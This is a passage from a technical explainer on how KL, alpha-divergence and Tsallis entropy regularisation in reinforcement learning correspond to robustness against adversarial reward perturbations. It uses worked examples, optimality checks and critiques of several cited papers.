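At α = 2, the modified rewards are no longer equal, even though the policy is optimal. Ortega and Lee's proof of indifference relies on the logarithm of zero being minus infinity. Here log_2(0) = −1, so the adversary's increase for the right exit stays finite and the proof no longer applies.

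Probabilities cannot be negative, and a Lagrange multiplier λ(a) enforces this for each action. It is zero for every action the agent takes. With it, the general rule for the optimal policy is

r(a) − Δr(a) = V − λ(a).

For the right exit, 0.95 = 1.05 − λ, so the multiplier λ is 0.1. The right exit's reward could therefore rise by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9, before the robot began to use it.

The failure of indifference is also less serious than it looks, because the worst case is not unique here. The robot never goes right, so raising the right exit's reward further does not help it and cannot make the perturbation infeasible. Any increase of 0.15 or more does the same damage. If the adversary raises the right exit by 0.25, both exits are worth 1.05 and the robot is indifferent between them again. The formula with log_α gives the smallest sufficient increase, and the multiplier is the additional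 amount that would equalise the exits. For α above 1, a test of optimality based on this formula should therefore require equal modified rewards only among the actions the agent takes, and require that no other action has a higher modified reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues stress that the adversary can still reduce the reward of this deterministic policy, unlike in the unregularised problem. The soft value is 1.05 instead of 1.1, and the adversary can take away 0.05. But the robot behaves exactly as it would with no penalty, so the regulariser has not made it more cautious, and the guarantee applies to a policy it would have followed anyway. With the KL penalty at the same β, the robot still goes right about one time in twenty.

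### When actions drop out

The slope of the penalty at zero probability determines whether an action's optimal probability can be zero. Under KL, this slope is infinite, so giving an action a small enough probability always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward. *Entropy-Generated Attention Beyond Softmax and Entmax* (2026) makes this argument for Shannon entropy. It also shows that Tsallis entropy, which is related to the α-divergence from a uniform reference policy, has a finite slope when its index is above 1, so the optimal probability can be zero. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) finds that every action keeps a positive probability for 0 < α ≤ 1.

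For α = 2 and n equally likely reference actions, the best policy is the one closest in straight-line distance to the list of rewards multiplied by β/n. At β = 1 the robot's list is (0.55, 0.40), and adding 0.025 to each entry gives the closest policy, (0.575, 0.425). At β = 10 the list is (5.5, 4.0), and the closest policy is (1, 0). *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced this projection for classification and attention under the name sparsemax, and contrasted it with softmax, the exponential rule behind KL-regularised policies, which never gives an option zero probability. With two options, sparsemax gives the higher-scoring one all the probability once their scaled scores differ by 1, as *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. For the robot this happens at β = 6.67.

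*Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) brought the same rule into reinforcement learning. A softmax policy gives some probability to every bad action, which is a clear drawback when there are many actions. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) argues that the sparse policy can perform better than the softmax policy for this reason, by a margin that grows with the number of actions. However, this comparison uses the original reward. A policy that drops an action gains nothing if the adversary raises that action's reward, and the guarantee does not rely on such a gain.

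*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) builds one of these penalties into PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, by reducing the reward at every step by the policy's Tsallis divergence from the uniform policy. Standard PPO adds its entropy bonus only to the training loss, and the paper reports that standard PPO fails on the exploration task DeepSea even at size 20. The duality concerns penalties in the reward, which count towards the total that the agent maximises.

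With two actions and a uniform reference policy, α = 2 and α = 3 give the same penalty and therefore the same feasible set. Brekelmans and colleagues list α = 3 with β = 5 among the cases in which the robot's policy gives the right exit zero probability, but their own definition gives it a probability of 0.125.

### How far one reward can fall

The most telling difference between the divergences is the largest cut the adversary can make to a single action. Consider a policy that always takes action a. Its worst-case loss is the whole cut to that action, and it also equals the policy's penalty. The largest possible cut is therefore the penalty for always taking a:

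(1/β) D_α(point mass at a‖π0) = [ π0(a)^(1−α) − 1 ] / [ βα(α − 1) ] for α > 0, α ≠ 1.

At α = 1 this becomes the KL limit, log(1/π0(a))/β. The figures below are for β = 10.

| α | Largest cut to action a | π0(a) = 1/2 | π0(a) = 1/100 | π0(a) = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4(1 − √π0(a))/β | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.400 |
| 1 (KL) | log(1/π0(a))/β | 0.069 | 0.461 | 1.38 |
| 2 | (1/π0(a) − 1)/(2β) | 0.050 | 4.95 | 50,000 |

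The order of the three limits reverses between the first column of figures and the last. For an action that the reference policy takes half the time, α = 2 allows the smallest cut, and for a one-in-a-million action it allows by far the largest. The limits for KL and α = 2 cross where π0(a) is about 0.28, so with a uniform reference policy over four or more actions, α = 2 allows a larger cut than KL.

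A higher α does not always mean a weaker adversary, so a picture of the set for one problem may not apply to others. Brekelmans and colleagues plot the set for two actions and find that at β = 10 the boundary is wider for α = −1 than for KL and tighter for α = 2 and α = 3. The sizes of the penalties imply this order when the reference policy is uniform. In problems with many actions, most of them improbable under the reference policy, the boundary is instead wider for α = 2 than for KL.

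Under KL the adversary can only approach the limit on a cut, but at α = 2 it can reach the limit by raising other rewards a finite amount. At the junction with β = 10, cutting the left exit's reward by 0.05 requires raising the right exit's by 0.15, and on a plot of the robust set the curved boundary becomes a straight vertical line at that point. For the one-in-a-million action, the full cut of 50,000 requires an increase of about 50,000 to everything else, so few real errors would come near it. Cuts of 5 or 100 require much smaller increases, and these are the ones that matter for protection.

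For α = 1/2 the limit stays below 4/β however rare the action is. If an agent always takes an action that the reference policy almost never takes, its penalty is nearly the same whether the reference probability is one in a million or one in a billion. The agent therefore has little protection against an overestimated reward for such an action. For other values of α between 0 and 1, the limit also has a ceiling, 1/(βα(1 − α)), which is lowest at α = 1/2. The ceiling grows without bound as α approaches 0, and at α = 0 the adversary can cut the reward of one action by any amount if it also raises the rewards of other actions, by amounts that grow exponentially with the size of the cut.

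*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* uses the same expressions, with the probability of the reference policy's least likely action in place of π0(a), to bound a quantity in its analysis of learning for long-run average reward. Its bound for α = 0 depends on the size of the rewards, which is consistent with the lack of an upper limit in that case. In the work of Brekelmans and colleagues, the expression for α > 0 is the most by which the soft value can fall below the value of the best action.

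A high limit can both help and hurt the agent. At α = 2 and β = 10, a policy that always took the one-in-a-million action would incur a penalty of 50,000, so it would need an enormous apparent reward to be worthwhile. Under KL, an apparent advantage of a little over 1.38 is enough. This difference is most obviously relevant to language models, because a pretrained model gives almost any particular long reply a minute probability. The choice between KL and chi-squared penalties therefore determines how high the learned reward for such a reply must be before the model departs from its usual replies.

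## Shannon and Tsallis entropy bonuses, where no reference policy appears

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus without specifying a reference policy. In a single decision with n actions, the Shannon bonus gives the same optimal policy as a KL penalty to the uniform policy, but its objective is higher by the constant (log n)/β. Each objective also equals the policy's worst-case reward over a set of possible rewards, so the bonus and the penalty must correspond to different sets.

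Without a reference policy, the worst-case perturbation is Δr(a) = (1/β) log π(a), and the limit on the adversary becomes

Σ_a exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1.

For the robot with exits worth (1.1, 0.8) and β = 1, the two versions compare as follows.

| | KL penalty to uniform | Shannon bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going left | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Δr for left | 0.139 | −0.554 |
| Δr for right | −0.161 | −0.854 |
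| Modified reward of each exit | 0.961 | 1.654 |
| Original reward in the set? | yes | no |

Both Shannon perturbations are negative, so the adversary raises both rewards. The original reward has Δr = 0 for both exits, which makes the sum 2 and violates the limit. The guarantee correctly excludes the original rewards, because the robot earns 0.972 under them, less than the guaranteed 1.654.

In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine wrote the set (for β = 1) as all rewards of the form r − log q, where q is any policy. Their example has two actions worth 2 and 1. The best policy takes the first with probability 0.731, and the worst-case rewards are 2.313 for both actions. With two actions, these rewards form a curve. In 2021 Eysenbach and Levine added the rewards above the curve and gave the adversary a budget ε. For a single decision, their condition is

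log Σ_a exp(Δr(a)) ≤ ε.

The worst case equals the entropy objective only at ε = 0, because a positive budget lets the adversary subtract a further ε from every reward. This contradicts their theorem, which has the two equal for some positive ε. With ε = log n, the condition is the KL limit for a uniform reference policy.

### Why entropy sets contain only reward increases

A deterministic policy has zero entropy, so if the robot always goes left, its entropy objective equals the left exit's reward, 1.1. The guarantee is that this policy receives at least 1.1 under every reward function in the set, so none of them can lower the left exit's reward. The same argument applies to every other action.

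This also works for Tsallis entropy, which replaces the logarithm in Shannon entropy with a power:

S_α(π) = (1 − Σ_a π(a)^α)/(α − 1).

Tsallis entropy approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. For every α > 0, it is zero for a deterministic policy, so the set of reward changes for a Tsallis bonus contains no reward cuts either.

Brekelmans and colleagues give a longer proof of a narrower result. They write the worst-case perturbation as a sum of two terms and show that neither is positive when 0 < α ≤ 1. The perturbation is never positive for α > 1 either, although they conclude that its sign is uncertain there because the second term can be positive. When it is, the first term outweighs it. For example, with two actions, α = 2, β = 1 and their scaling of the entropy by 1/α, the perturbation is −(1 − π(a))².

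The argument requires a finite set of actions. If actions are real numbers, a policy has a probability density, which can exceed one, so log π can be positive and the entropy can be negative.

### Does stronger regularisation reduce robustness?

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine conclude that more weight on entropy makes the set smaller, a result they call somewhat surprising. Suppose both of the robot's exits turn out to be worth 0.1 more than expected. At β = 10, where the bonus is weaker, the sum in the limit is 2 exp(−1) = 0.74, so these rewards are in the set. At β = 1 it is 2 exp(−0.1) = 1.81, so they are not. Any reward function in the set at one strength is also in the set at every weaker strength. Eysenbach and Levine add that a larger set is not always desirable, because a policy that had to be robust to everything would do nothing.

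Brekelmans and colleagues reply that the missing reference policy causes this result. Moving each entropy set down by (log n)/β turns it into the KL set, which always contains the original reward. Because the shift is largest where regularisation is strongest, it reverses the order of the sets, so the KL sets grow as regularisation gets stronger.

The 2021 appendix also covers the converse question of which other rewards a policy is robust to if it must be robust to some reward r'. Its discussion is inconsistent, since two sentences favour weak regularisation while the caption and the closing sentence favour strong regularisation. Brekelmans and colleagues observe that the accompanying plot matches their KL sets, which supports the caption. The two match because training on r' minus (log n)/β puts r' itself on the boundary of an entropy set, and the entropy set around that lowered reward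 is exactly the KL set around r'.

### Bookkeeping and substance

In a single decision, the entropy and KL guarantees each follow from the other. A reward function is in the entropy set exactly when the same function, lowered by (log n)/β for every action, is in the KL set, and this shift lowers every policy's expected reward by the same constant. A policy trained with an entropy bonus can therefore withstand some reward cuts as well as increases. The robot has the same policy in both columns of the table, so it also withstands a cut of 0.139 at the left exit combined with an increase of 0.161 at the right.

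The two claims about regularisation strength are also compatible, because the guaranteed value changes along with the set. Strengthening regularisation by lowering β from 10 to 0.1 raises the robot's entropy objective from 1.105 to 7.883, and fewer reward functions give the robot at least that higher value. The same change lowers the KL objective from 1.036 to 0.951, and more reward functions give the robot at least that lower value. The KL convention is better for judging reward errors, because its sets all contain the reward that the designer wrote down, and one can read every perturbation as an error in that reward.

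The arbitrariness is easy to see when actions are continuous. For actions in an interval of length L, the constant is (log L)/β, so it depends on the units of measurement. If the interval has length one, the constant is zero and the entropy set and the KL set coincide.

An example in the 2021 paper shows how much the constant can affect which rewards are in the set. Actions range from −10 to 10, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target action. The adversary moves the target by Δa and halves the weight of the distance penalty. For targets well inside the range, the left-hand side of Eysenbach and Levine's condition is then very nearly Δa² + ½ log(2π), or Δa² + 0.919. The paper also adds log 20, which the integral does not produce. With a budget of zero, this change is infeasible even if the target stays where it is. With a budget of log 20, which corresponds to a KL penalty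 to the uniform policy, the adversary can move the target by up to 1.44.

The choice of reference policy, by contrast, has real consequences. A KL penalty to any π0 that gives every action some probability equals a Shannon bonus plus a change in the reward:

−(1/β) KL(π‖π0) = (1/β) H(π) + (1/β) Σ_a π(a) log π0(a).

With a uniform π0 the last term is the constant −(log n)/β. With any other π0 it differs between actions and changes the policy.

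Without an explicit reference policy, the list of actions determines this choice. Suppose the designer lists the robot's right exit twice, as two actions that lead to the same place. The task is unchanged, but under the entropy bonus at β = 1, the probability of going left drops from 0.574 to 0.403 and the soft value rises from 1.654 to 2.009. A KL penalty to the uniform policy over the three actions also gives a probability of 0.403. But with a KL penalty, the designer can instead choose the reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which restores the probability of 0.574 and the value of 0.961.

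### Tsallis entropy and the number of actions

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Tsallis Reinforcement Learning*, unify the different entropy bonuses by adding (1/β) S_α(π) to the reward, with any α > 0 (they write q for α). The best policy is softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. As α grows without bound, the bonus vanishes and the policy becomes greedy. They leave out α ≤ 0 because S_α is then convex and would not serve as a bonus for randomising.

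The largest possible bonus is the entropy of the uniform policy, and Lee and colleagues use it to bound the soft value:

best action's value ≤ soft value ≤ best action's value + (1/β) S_α(uniform).

With an entropy bonus, the soft value is always at least as high as the best action's value, whereas a divergence penalty keeps it at or below that value. The largest possible excess under an entropy bonus depends on the number of actions. The table gives this maximum for β = 1, which is S_α(uniform).

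| α | Formula | 2 actions | 100 actions | 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2(√n − 1) | 0.828 | 18 | 1,998 |
| 1 (Shannon) | log n | 0.693 | 4.61 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 1 − 1/n | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Applying the guarantee to the uniform policy shows that every reward function in the adversary's set has an average over all actions at least S_α(uniform)/β higher than the original average. With a million actions and a Shannon bonus at β = 1, the increase is at least 13.8. In a single decision, S_α(uniform)/β is also the most that randomising can lower the agent's expected reward, under the original rewards, compared with the best action. For α = 2 this loss stays below 1/β however many actions there are.

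For α other than 1, moving from an entropy bonus to a divergence penalty takes more than a constant. If the uniform reference policy gives each action probability 1/n, then

D_α(π‖uniform) = (n^(α−1) − 1)/(α(α − 1)) − (n^(α−1)/α) S_α(π).

Brekelmans and colleagues omit the factor n^(α−1) when they say that the two quantities differ only by a factor of 1/α and a constant. Their calculation sets π0(a) = 1 for every action, which does not define a policy because these values sum to n instead of 1.

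The factor changes the robot's behaviour. At α = 2 and β = 1, the robot goes left with probability 0.65 under the bonus ½S_2 and 0.575 under the divergence from a properly normalised uniform policy, which is twice as strong. The bonus in Lee and colleagues' framework has no factor of ½ and also gives 0.575, but only because n^(α−1)/α equals one for two actions at α = 2. With a hundred actions, that expression equals 50. Changing β can undo the difference. The normalised penalty at β = 2 gives the same policy, (0.65, 0.35), as the bonus ½S_2 at β = 1. Copying a value of β from one formula to the other without this adjustment gives a different policy and a different set.

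In Lee and colleagues' framework at α = 2, a policy that uses k actions gives zero probability to any action whose reward is at least 2/(βk) below the average reward of those k. With a hundred equally good actions in use and β = 1, an action that is only 0.02 worse is dropped. Under the normalised divergence penalty the gap is n/(βk), where n is the total number of actions, so the extra action would have to be 1.01 worse. A Tsallis bonus of fixed weight therefore becomes much more selective as the list of actions grows, while the gap under the normalised penalty depends on the share of actions in use.

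Lee and colleagues also extend the framework to sequences of decisions, where the soft value replaces the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation. In simulated robot control, they find that the best α depends on the task. A Shannon bonus can stop the agent from exploiting the best action, while a sparse policy can explore too little and settle on a poor action.

### When episodes vary in length

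Over a sequence of decisions, the agent collects the constant (log n)/β at every step. If every episode has the same length, the total is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. This is true in the settings of Eysenbach and Levine, who assume a fixed number of steps, and Brekelmans and colleagues, who assume a discounted problem that never ends.

In many tasks, however, the agent's choices determine when the episode ends, and each additional step adds another constant. Shannon entropy over a finite set of actions is never negative, so the bonus rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, whereas a KL penalty gives no reward for an extra step and penalises any departure from π0.

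Suppose a robot can either finish a task, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which earns nothing and leaves it facing the same choice. With γ = 0.9, waiting only delays the reward, so an unregularised robot finishes at once. With regularisation, the soft value V of the waiting state satisfies one of two equations at β = 1:

V = log( exp(1) + exp(0.9V) ) for the Shannon bonus, and

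V = log( ½ exp(1) + ½ exp(0.9V) ) for the KL penalty to the uniform policy.

| | Shannon bonus | KL penalty to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value V | 2.506 | 0.916 |
| Probability of finishing at each step | 0.222 | 0.544 |
| Average number of steps | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Expected discounted reward | 0.740 | 0.923 |

The robot with the Shannon bonus waits more than three-quarters of the time, because each wait lets it collect another entropy bonus. Omitting the reference policy here changes the robot's policy as well as the guarantee. Subtracting (log n)/β from the reward at every step before the end removes the incentive to wait and turns the Shannon bonus back into the KL penalty.

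The same problem can arise even when length does not vary, if some states offer more actions than others. The constant is then larger in states with more actions, so the Shannon bonus draws the agent towards them whether or not the extra actions are useful.

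## Extending the result to sequential decisions and checking a policy

When one decision leads to another, the adversary can alter the reward in every state the agent might reach, and the policy determines how often the agent encounters each alteration. In the robot example, the robot now has a choice in the room behind the left exit. It can collect the reward of 1 or leave with nothing, and either action ends the task. As before, the left exit pays 0.2, the right exit pays 0.8 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9.

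### Occupancy measures and flow constraints

The occupancy measure turns a whole sequence of decisions into one list of numbers. For a policy π,

μ(a,s) = (1 − γ) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t 1(a_t = a, s_t = s) ],

where 1(·) equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one. If the robot goes left with probability p, the junction has a share of 0.1 and the room a share of 0.09p. The rest belongs to an end state in which nothing more happens. The expected discounted reward is ⟨μ, r⟩ divided by 1 − γ.

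Not every list of shares comes from a policy, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. The Bellman flow constraints express this:

Σ_a μ(a,s) = (1 − γ) ν(s) + γ Σ_{a',s'} P(s|a',s') μ(a',s') for every state s.

Here ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s|a',s') is the probability of moving to s after action a' in state s'. For the room, the right-hand side is 0.9 times the share of going left at the junction, or 0.9 × 0.1p. Any non-negative list that satisfies these constraints comes from the policy π(a|s) = μ(a,s)/μ(s), where μ(s) is the total share of state s.

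Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programme: maximise ⟨μ, r⟩ over non-negative μ, subject to the flow constraints. Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value and one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual variables are state values V(s):

minimise (1 − γ) Σ_s ν(s) V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ r(a,s) + γ E[V(s')] for every a and s.

The right-hand side of the constraint is the action value Q(a,s), so V(s) must be at least the value of the best action. For the robot, the smallest values of V(s) that satisfy this are 1 for the room and 1.1 for the junction.

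### Why each state has its own limit

With a penalty on the policy, the linear programme becomes

maximise ⟨μ, r⟩ − (1/β) Σ_s μ(s) D(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)),

where D is the KL divergence or another alpha-divergence. The penalty is convex in μ, and it grows in proportion to the time spent in a state. An agent that visits a state twice as often and acts the same way there incurs twice the penalty.

This proportionality determines the conjugate. Let S(s) be the soft value of the perturbation in state s. Then

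Ω*(Δr) = sup over μ(s) ≥ 0 of Σ_s μ(s) S(s).

If S(s) is at most zero in every state, the best choice is μ = 0, so the conjugate is zero. If S(s) is positive in even one state, the sum grows without bound as μ(s) grows there, so the conjugate is infinite. The adversary therefore incurs no penalty for a perturbation that meets the limit in every state, and it cannot use any other. For KL, the exponential average must be at most one in each state separately. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) works in the opposite direction and reaches the same structure, deriving a separate penalty for each state from a separate set of reward errors.

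Brekelmans and colleagues write the KL conjugate differently, as the exponential average minus one, weighted by μ(s) and summed over states, but they give the limit for each state separately. A limit on the weighted sum alone would produce the same worst case for any one policy, but the set of allowed perturbations would change with the policy. Husain and colleagues obtain a third version for soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm with an entropy bonus, in which the penalty on the adversary depends only on the state with the largest exponential average. At the optimum that largest average is one, so every state again meets the KL limit.

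The dual changes in one place. For given values V, the agent's side of the problem is the conjugate evaluated at Q − V, which is finite only if the soft value of Q(·,s) − V(s) is at most zero. Subtracting V(s) from every action value lowers the soft value by exactly V(s), so the constraint becomes

V(s) ≥ soft value of Q(·,s).

The soft value replaces the value of the best action. The smallest solution satisfies the constraint with equality in every state, and this equality is the soft Bellman equation. For the robot with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the equation gives the following figures.

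| State | Action | Q | V | Probability | Q − V | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | left | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.490 | −0.021 | 0.221 |
| Junction | right | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.510 | 0.021 | 0.779 |
| Room | collect | 1.000 | 0.620 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 0.620 |
| Room | leave | 0.000 | 0.620 | 0.269 | −0.620 | 0.620 |

Before the room included a choice, the robot went left with probability 0.574. Now it is slightly more likely to take the right exit, because the adversary can cut the reward for collecting by 0.380.

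### The worst-case perturbation equals the advantage

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy is π0(a|s) exp(β(Q(a,s) − V(s))). Taking logarithms gives

Δr(a,s) = (1/β) log( π(a|s)/π0(a|s) ) = Q(a,s) − V(s).

The left-hand equality gives the worst-case perturbation from the single-decision case, and the right-hand side is the advantage. At the optimum, the adversary reduces each action's reward by the amount by which the action's value exceeds the state's value.

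Brekelmans and colleagues prove this for every alpha-divergence. The optimal μ maximises ⟨μ, Q − V⟩ minus the penalty, so at that point the penalty's slope must equal Q − V for every action the agent takes. The penalty's slope is also the worst-case perturbation. For actions the agent never takes, the multiplier λ appears again:

Δr(a,s) = Q(a,s) − V(s) + λ(a,s), with λ(a,s) ≥ 0, and λ(a,s) = 0 if π(a|s) > 0.

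In the one-step example with α = 2 and β = 10, the right exit had Q = 0.8, V = 1.05 and λ = 0.1, which gives the Δr of −0.15 found earlier. This confirms the plus sign before λ in the main result, although one equation in an appendix to the paper has a minus sign there.

The advantages here average to (1/β)D(π‖π0) under the policy, not to zero as ordinary advantages do, because the soft value includes the penalty. In the room, the average is 0.731 × 0.380 − 0.269 × 0.620 = 0.111, which is the reward the robot loses to the adversary there.

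### The value form

Husain and colleagues describe the worst-case reward through state values, without mentioning the policy. For any function V, define

r_V(a,s) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

They show that the worst-case reward has this form, with V solving the dual problem. They assume that the adversary's penalty never decreases when it lowers rewards, and show that a mild reformulation makes the assumption hold for any concave objective.

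Under r_V, the discounted rewards along a path are V(s_0) − γV(s_1), then γV(s_1) − γ²V(s_2), and so on. In the sum, everything cancels except V(s_0), so every policy earns the same expected total. This extends the indifference between actions in a single decision to whole plans. In the last column of the table, for example, going left and then collecting earns 0.221 + 0.9 × 0.620 = 0.779, and leaving the room with nothing or going right earns the same.

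This weakens a result that Husain and colleagues call striking, that the regularised policy is also optimal for the worst-case reward without a penalty. If that reward is r_V, every other policy is optimal for it too. The regularised policy is special because its lowest expected reward over the whole set of rewards is the highest of any policy, which testing against r_V alone cannot show.

The perturbation behind r_V is r − r_V = Q − V, so at the optimum it agrees with the policy form for every action the agent takes. For an action the agent never takes, the value form omits λ and raises the reward further, which does no extra damage.

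Away from the optimum, the policy form gives the worst-case reward for one particular policy, good or bad, while the value form gives an upper bound on the regularised value of every policy. If V(s) is at least the soft value of Q(·,s) in every state, the adversary can impose r_V, so no policy can have a regularised value above V in the starting state.

### Checking a policy

The identity gives a test of whether a policy is optimal for its reward, reference policy and β.

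1. Compute Δr from the policy, using (1/β) log(π/π0) for KL or (1/β) log_α(π/π0) + ψ for another alpha-divergence.
2. Find the policy's regularised values by solving V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)Q(a,s) − (1/β)D(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)) for all states together, with Q(a,s) = r(a,s) + γE[V(s')]. These equations are linear in V.
3. Compare Δr with Q − V. They must be equal for every action the policy takes, and Q − V must be no larger than Δr for every action it never takes.

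A policy that passes the check in every state is optimal, because its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below one.

Suppose the robot uses its old probabilities at the junction, 0.574 for left and 0.426 for right, but acts optimally in the room. Step 1 gives Δr = (0.139, −0.161). The junction's value under this policy is 0.765, so Q − V is −0.007 for left and 0.035 for right. Q − V − Δr is therefore −0.145 for left and 0.196 for right. In the room it is zero for both actions, so the policy is wrong only at the junction.

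The differences always average to zero under the policy. Shifting probability from an action with a negative difference to one with a positive difference raises the regularised value, so here the robot should go right more often. Under a KL penalty, multiplying each probability by exp(β × difference) and rescaling gives the best policy for the current action values. Since the policy in the room is already correct, one such step changes the junction probabilities to (0.490, 0.510).

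One can also calculate the cost of the error exactly. Under a KL penalty, a policy's regularised value falls short of the optimum by

(1/β) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π*(·|s_t) ) ],

where π* is the optimal policy. This follows from substituting the advantage identity into the reward and cancelling the values along the path. For the robot it is 0.014, the difference between 0.779 and 0.765. Brekelmans and colleagues derive a more general expression for such shortfalls as a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function and one of its tangents.

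In each state, the modified values Q − Δr must be equal across actions and also equal to V(s). Checking only that they are equal across actions can miss an error. Suppose the robot wrongly assigns the room a value of 1. It then computes Q = (1.1, 0.8) and goes left with probability 0.574, and both modified values at the junction are 0.961. The error appears only when the room's assumed value of 1 is compared with the modified values there, which are 0.620.

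A mismatch may also mean that the person checking has the wrong β, reference policy or reward. A match cannot show that the reward is right, because every policy that gives each action positive probability is optimal for some reward. One such reward is the policy's own worst-case perturbation, for which V = 0 in every state.

A policy that fails the check is still guaranteed its own regularised value. For the robot with the old probabilities, that value is 0.765, and retraining would raise it to 0.779.

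### Path consistency

The same condition appeared in reinforcement learning before anyone connected it with an adversary. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) considers a Shannon entropy bonus and an environment in which each action leads to one definite next state s'. The optimal policy and values then satisfy

V(s) = r(a,s) − (1/β) log π(a|s) + γV(s')

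for every action, including those the policy rarely takes. Applying this repeatedly gives a condition on any sequence of actions:

V(s_1) = Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} γ^{i−1} [ r(a_i,s_i) − (1/β) log π(a_i|s_i) ] + γ^{t−1} V(s_t).

The term (1/β) log π is the entropy adversary's perturbation, so the condition is the advantage identity summed along a path. Nachum and colleagues train a parameterised policy and value function to reduce the gap between the two sides of this condition. Because the condition holds for any actions, the algorithm can learn from data that a different policy collected. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a successor, Trust-PCL, which replaces the entropy bonus with a relative-entropy penalty and so introduces a reference policy.

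*Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* extends the condition to Tsallis entropy at α = 2. Its version contains a multiplier for unused actions and another quantity, Λ(s), which the algorithm learns separately for each state. Brekelmans and colleagues identify Λ(s) with the correction ψ (up to a constant that depends on how one scales the entropy). This means that, with a finite list of actions, one can calculate it directly from the policy's probabilities. They also generalise the condition to any alpha-divergence and any reference policy:

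r(a,s) + γE[V(s')] − (1/β) log_α( π(a|s)/π0(a|s) ) − ψ(s) = V(s) − λ(a,s).

### What neural networks do to the check

In a large problem, neural networks estimate the policy and the values, and the two sides of the equation never match exactly. If they differ by at most ε for every action in every state under a KL penalty, the estimated values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true optimal values. With γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 everywhere allows an error of up to 1. In practice, we cannot establish this bound, because we can measure the mismatch only in states that appear in the data. A small average mismatch in those states is weak evidence that the mismatch is small in states the agent has not visited.

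Random transitions also make the condition harder to check, because it contains the expected value of the next state, while a single observation supplies only one next state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of each observed next state differs from its expected value by 0.9, so the mean squared mismatch is 0.81 even for a perfect policy. Separating this noise from a real error requires the transition probabilities or many samples of the same action in the same state.

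The comparison can also become circular. Some algorithms train a single network for Q, compute V as its soft value, and define the policy as π0 exp(β(Q − V)). If the checker takes Q from that network, Δr automatically equals Q − V, however poor the network is. The checker must compute Q as r + γE[V(s')], using actual rewards and transitions. The guarantee should likewise use the regularised value the policy achieves rather than the network's estimate, which may be too high.

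### The grid world

Brekelmans and colleagues apply the check to a small grid world, where a table can hold every value and none of these problems arises. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It receives 5 for picking up a reward pill and −1 for stepping into water, and every other move earns zero. They train the agent by tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, at three regularisation strengths, and colour each action in each square by its worst-case perturbation.

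At the two stronger settings, the adversary cuts the reward for moving right to the goal from the square on its left, and raises the rewards for moving up or down from that square towards the water. The perturbations are large at the strongest setting, where the regularised objective is lowest. At the weakest setting, the agent behaves almost deterministically and the adversary can do little, because with four actions and a uniform reference policy every cut must be smaller than (log 4)/β.

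For all three policies, the modified values are equal across the actions in each square and match the square's soft value, which differs from square to square. This confirms that training found the optimal regularised policies. It also means that the coloured maps plot the advantage function. They show what the adversary would do, but they don't test how well the agents perform when somebody changes the rewards.

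The paper calls the penalty Shannon entropy in one caption and KL divergence in another. If picking up the pill ends the episode, the two penalties generally produce different policies, for the same reason that the entropy bonus made the waiting robot delay. Comparing the modified values with V distinguishes them, but checking only that the values are equal across actions does not, because using the wrong penalty shifts all four values in a square by (log 4)/β.

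### Penalties on the whole occupancy measure

Some algorithms penalise departures from a reference occupancy measure μ0(a,s) instead of a reference policy. Relative entropy policy search is one example. The penalty now covers where the agent goes as well as what it does there. For KL, the worst-case perturbation is (1/β) log( μ(a,s)/μ0(a,s) ), and the adversary faces a single limit:

Σ_{a,s} μ0(a,s) exp(βΔr(a,s)) ≤ 1.

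The adversary now has one budget across all states, so it can offset cuts in one state with increases in another. Suppose the reference spends 90% of its time in state A and 10% in state B, and β = 1. The adversary can lower every reward in B by 1 if it raises every reward in A by 0.212. The cut to all of B's rewards can approach log 10, or about 2.303, and this limit is higher for states that the reference visits less often. Under a policy penalty, the adversary cannot lower every reward in a state, because the average reward under π0 cannot fall in any state.

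This covers a mistake that policy penalties leave out, in which the designer overrates everything about an unfamiliar situation. The protection has a cost. If π0 is the policy implied by μ0, then

KL(μ‖μ0) = KL( μ(s)‖μ0(s) ) + Σ_s μ(s) KL( π(·|s)‖π0(·|s) ),

where the first term on the right compares the shares of time spent in each state. The occupancy penalty is therefore at least as large as the policy penalty at the same β, and the guaranteed value is no higher. Every perturbation that meets the separate limits also meets the joint one, so the set is at least as large. An overestimate of every reward by the same amount remains outside it, since the average reward under μ0 cannot fall.

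The check becomes harder because it requires knowing how often the policy visits each state, which depends on its behaviour in the other states. At the optimum, (1/β) log(μ/μ0) still equals Q − V, but V is now only the multiplier on the flow constraint and no longer equals the soft value of the actions in its state.

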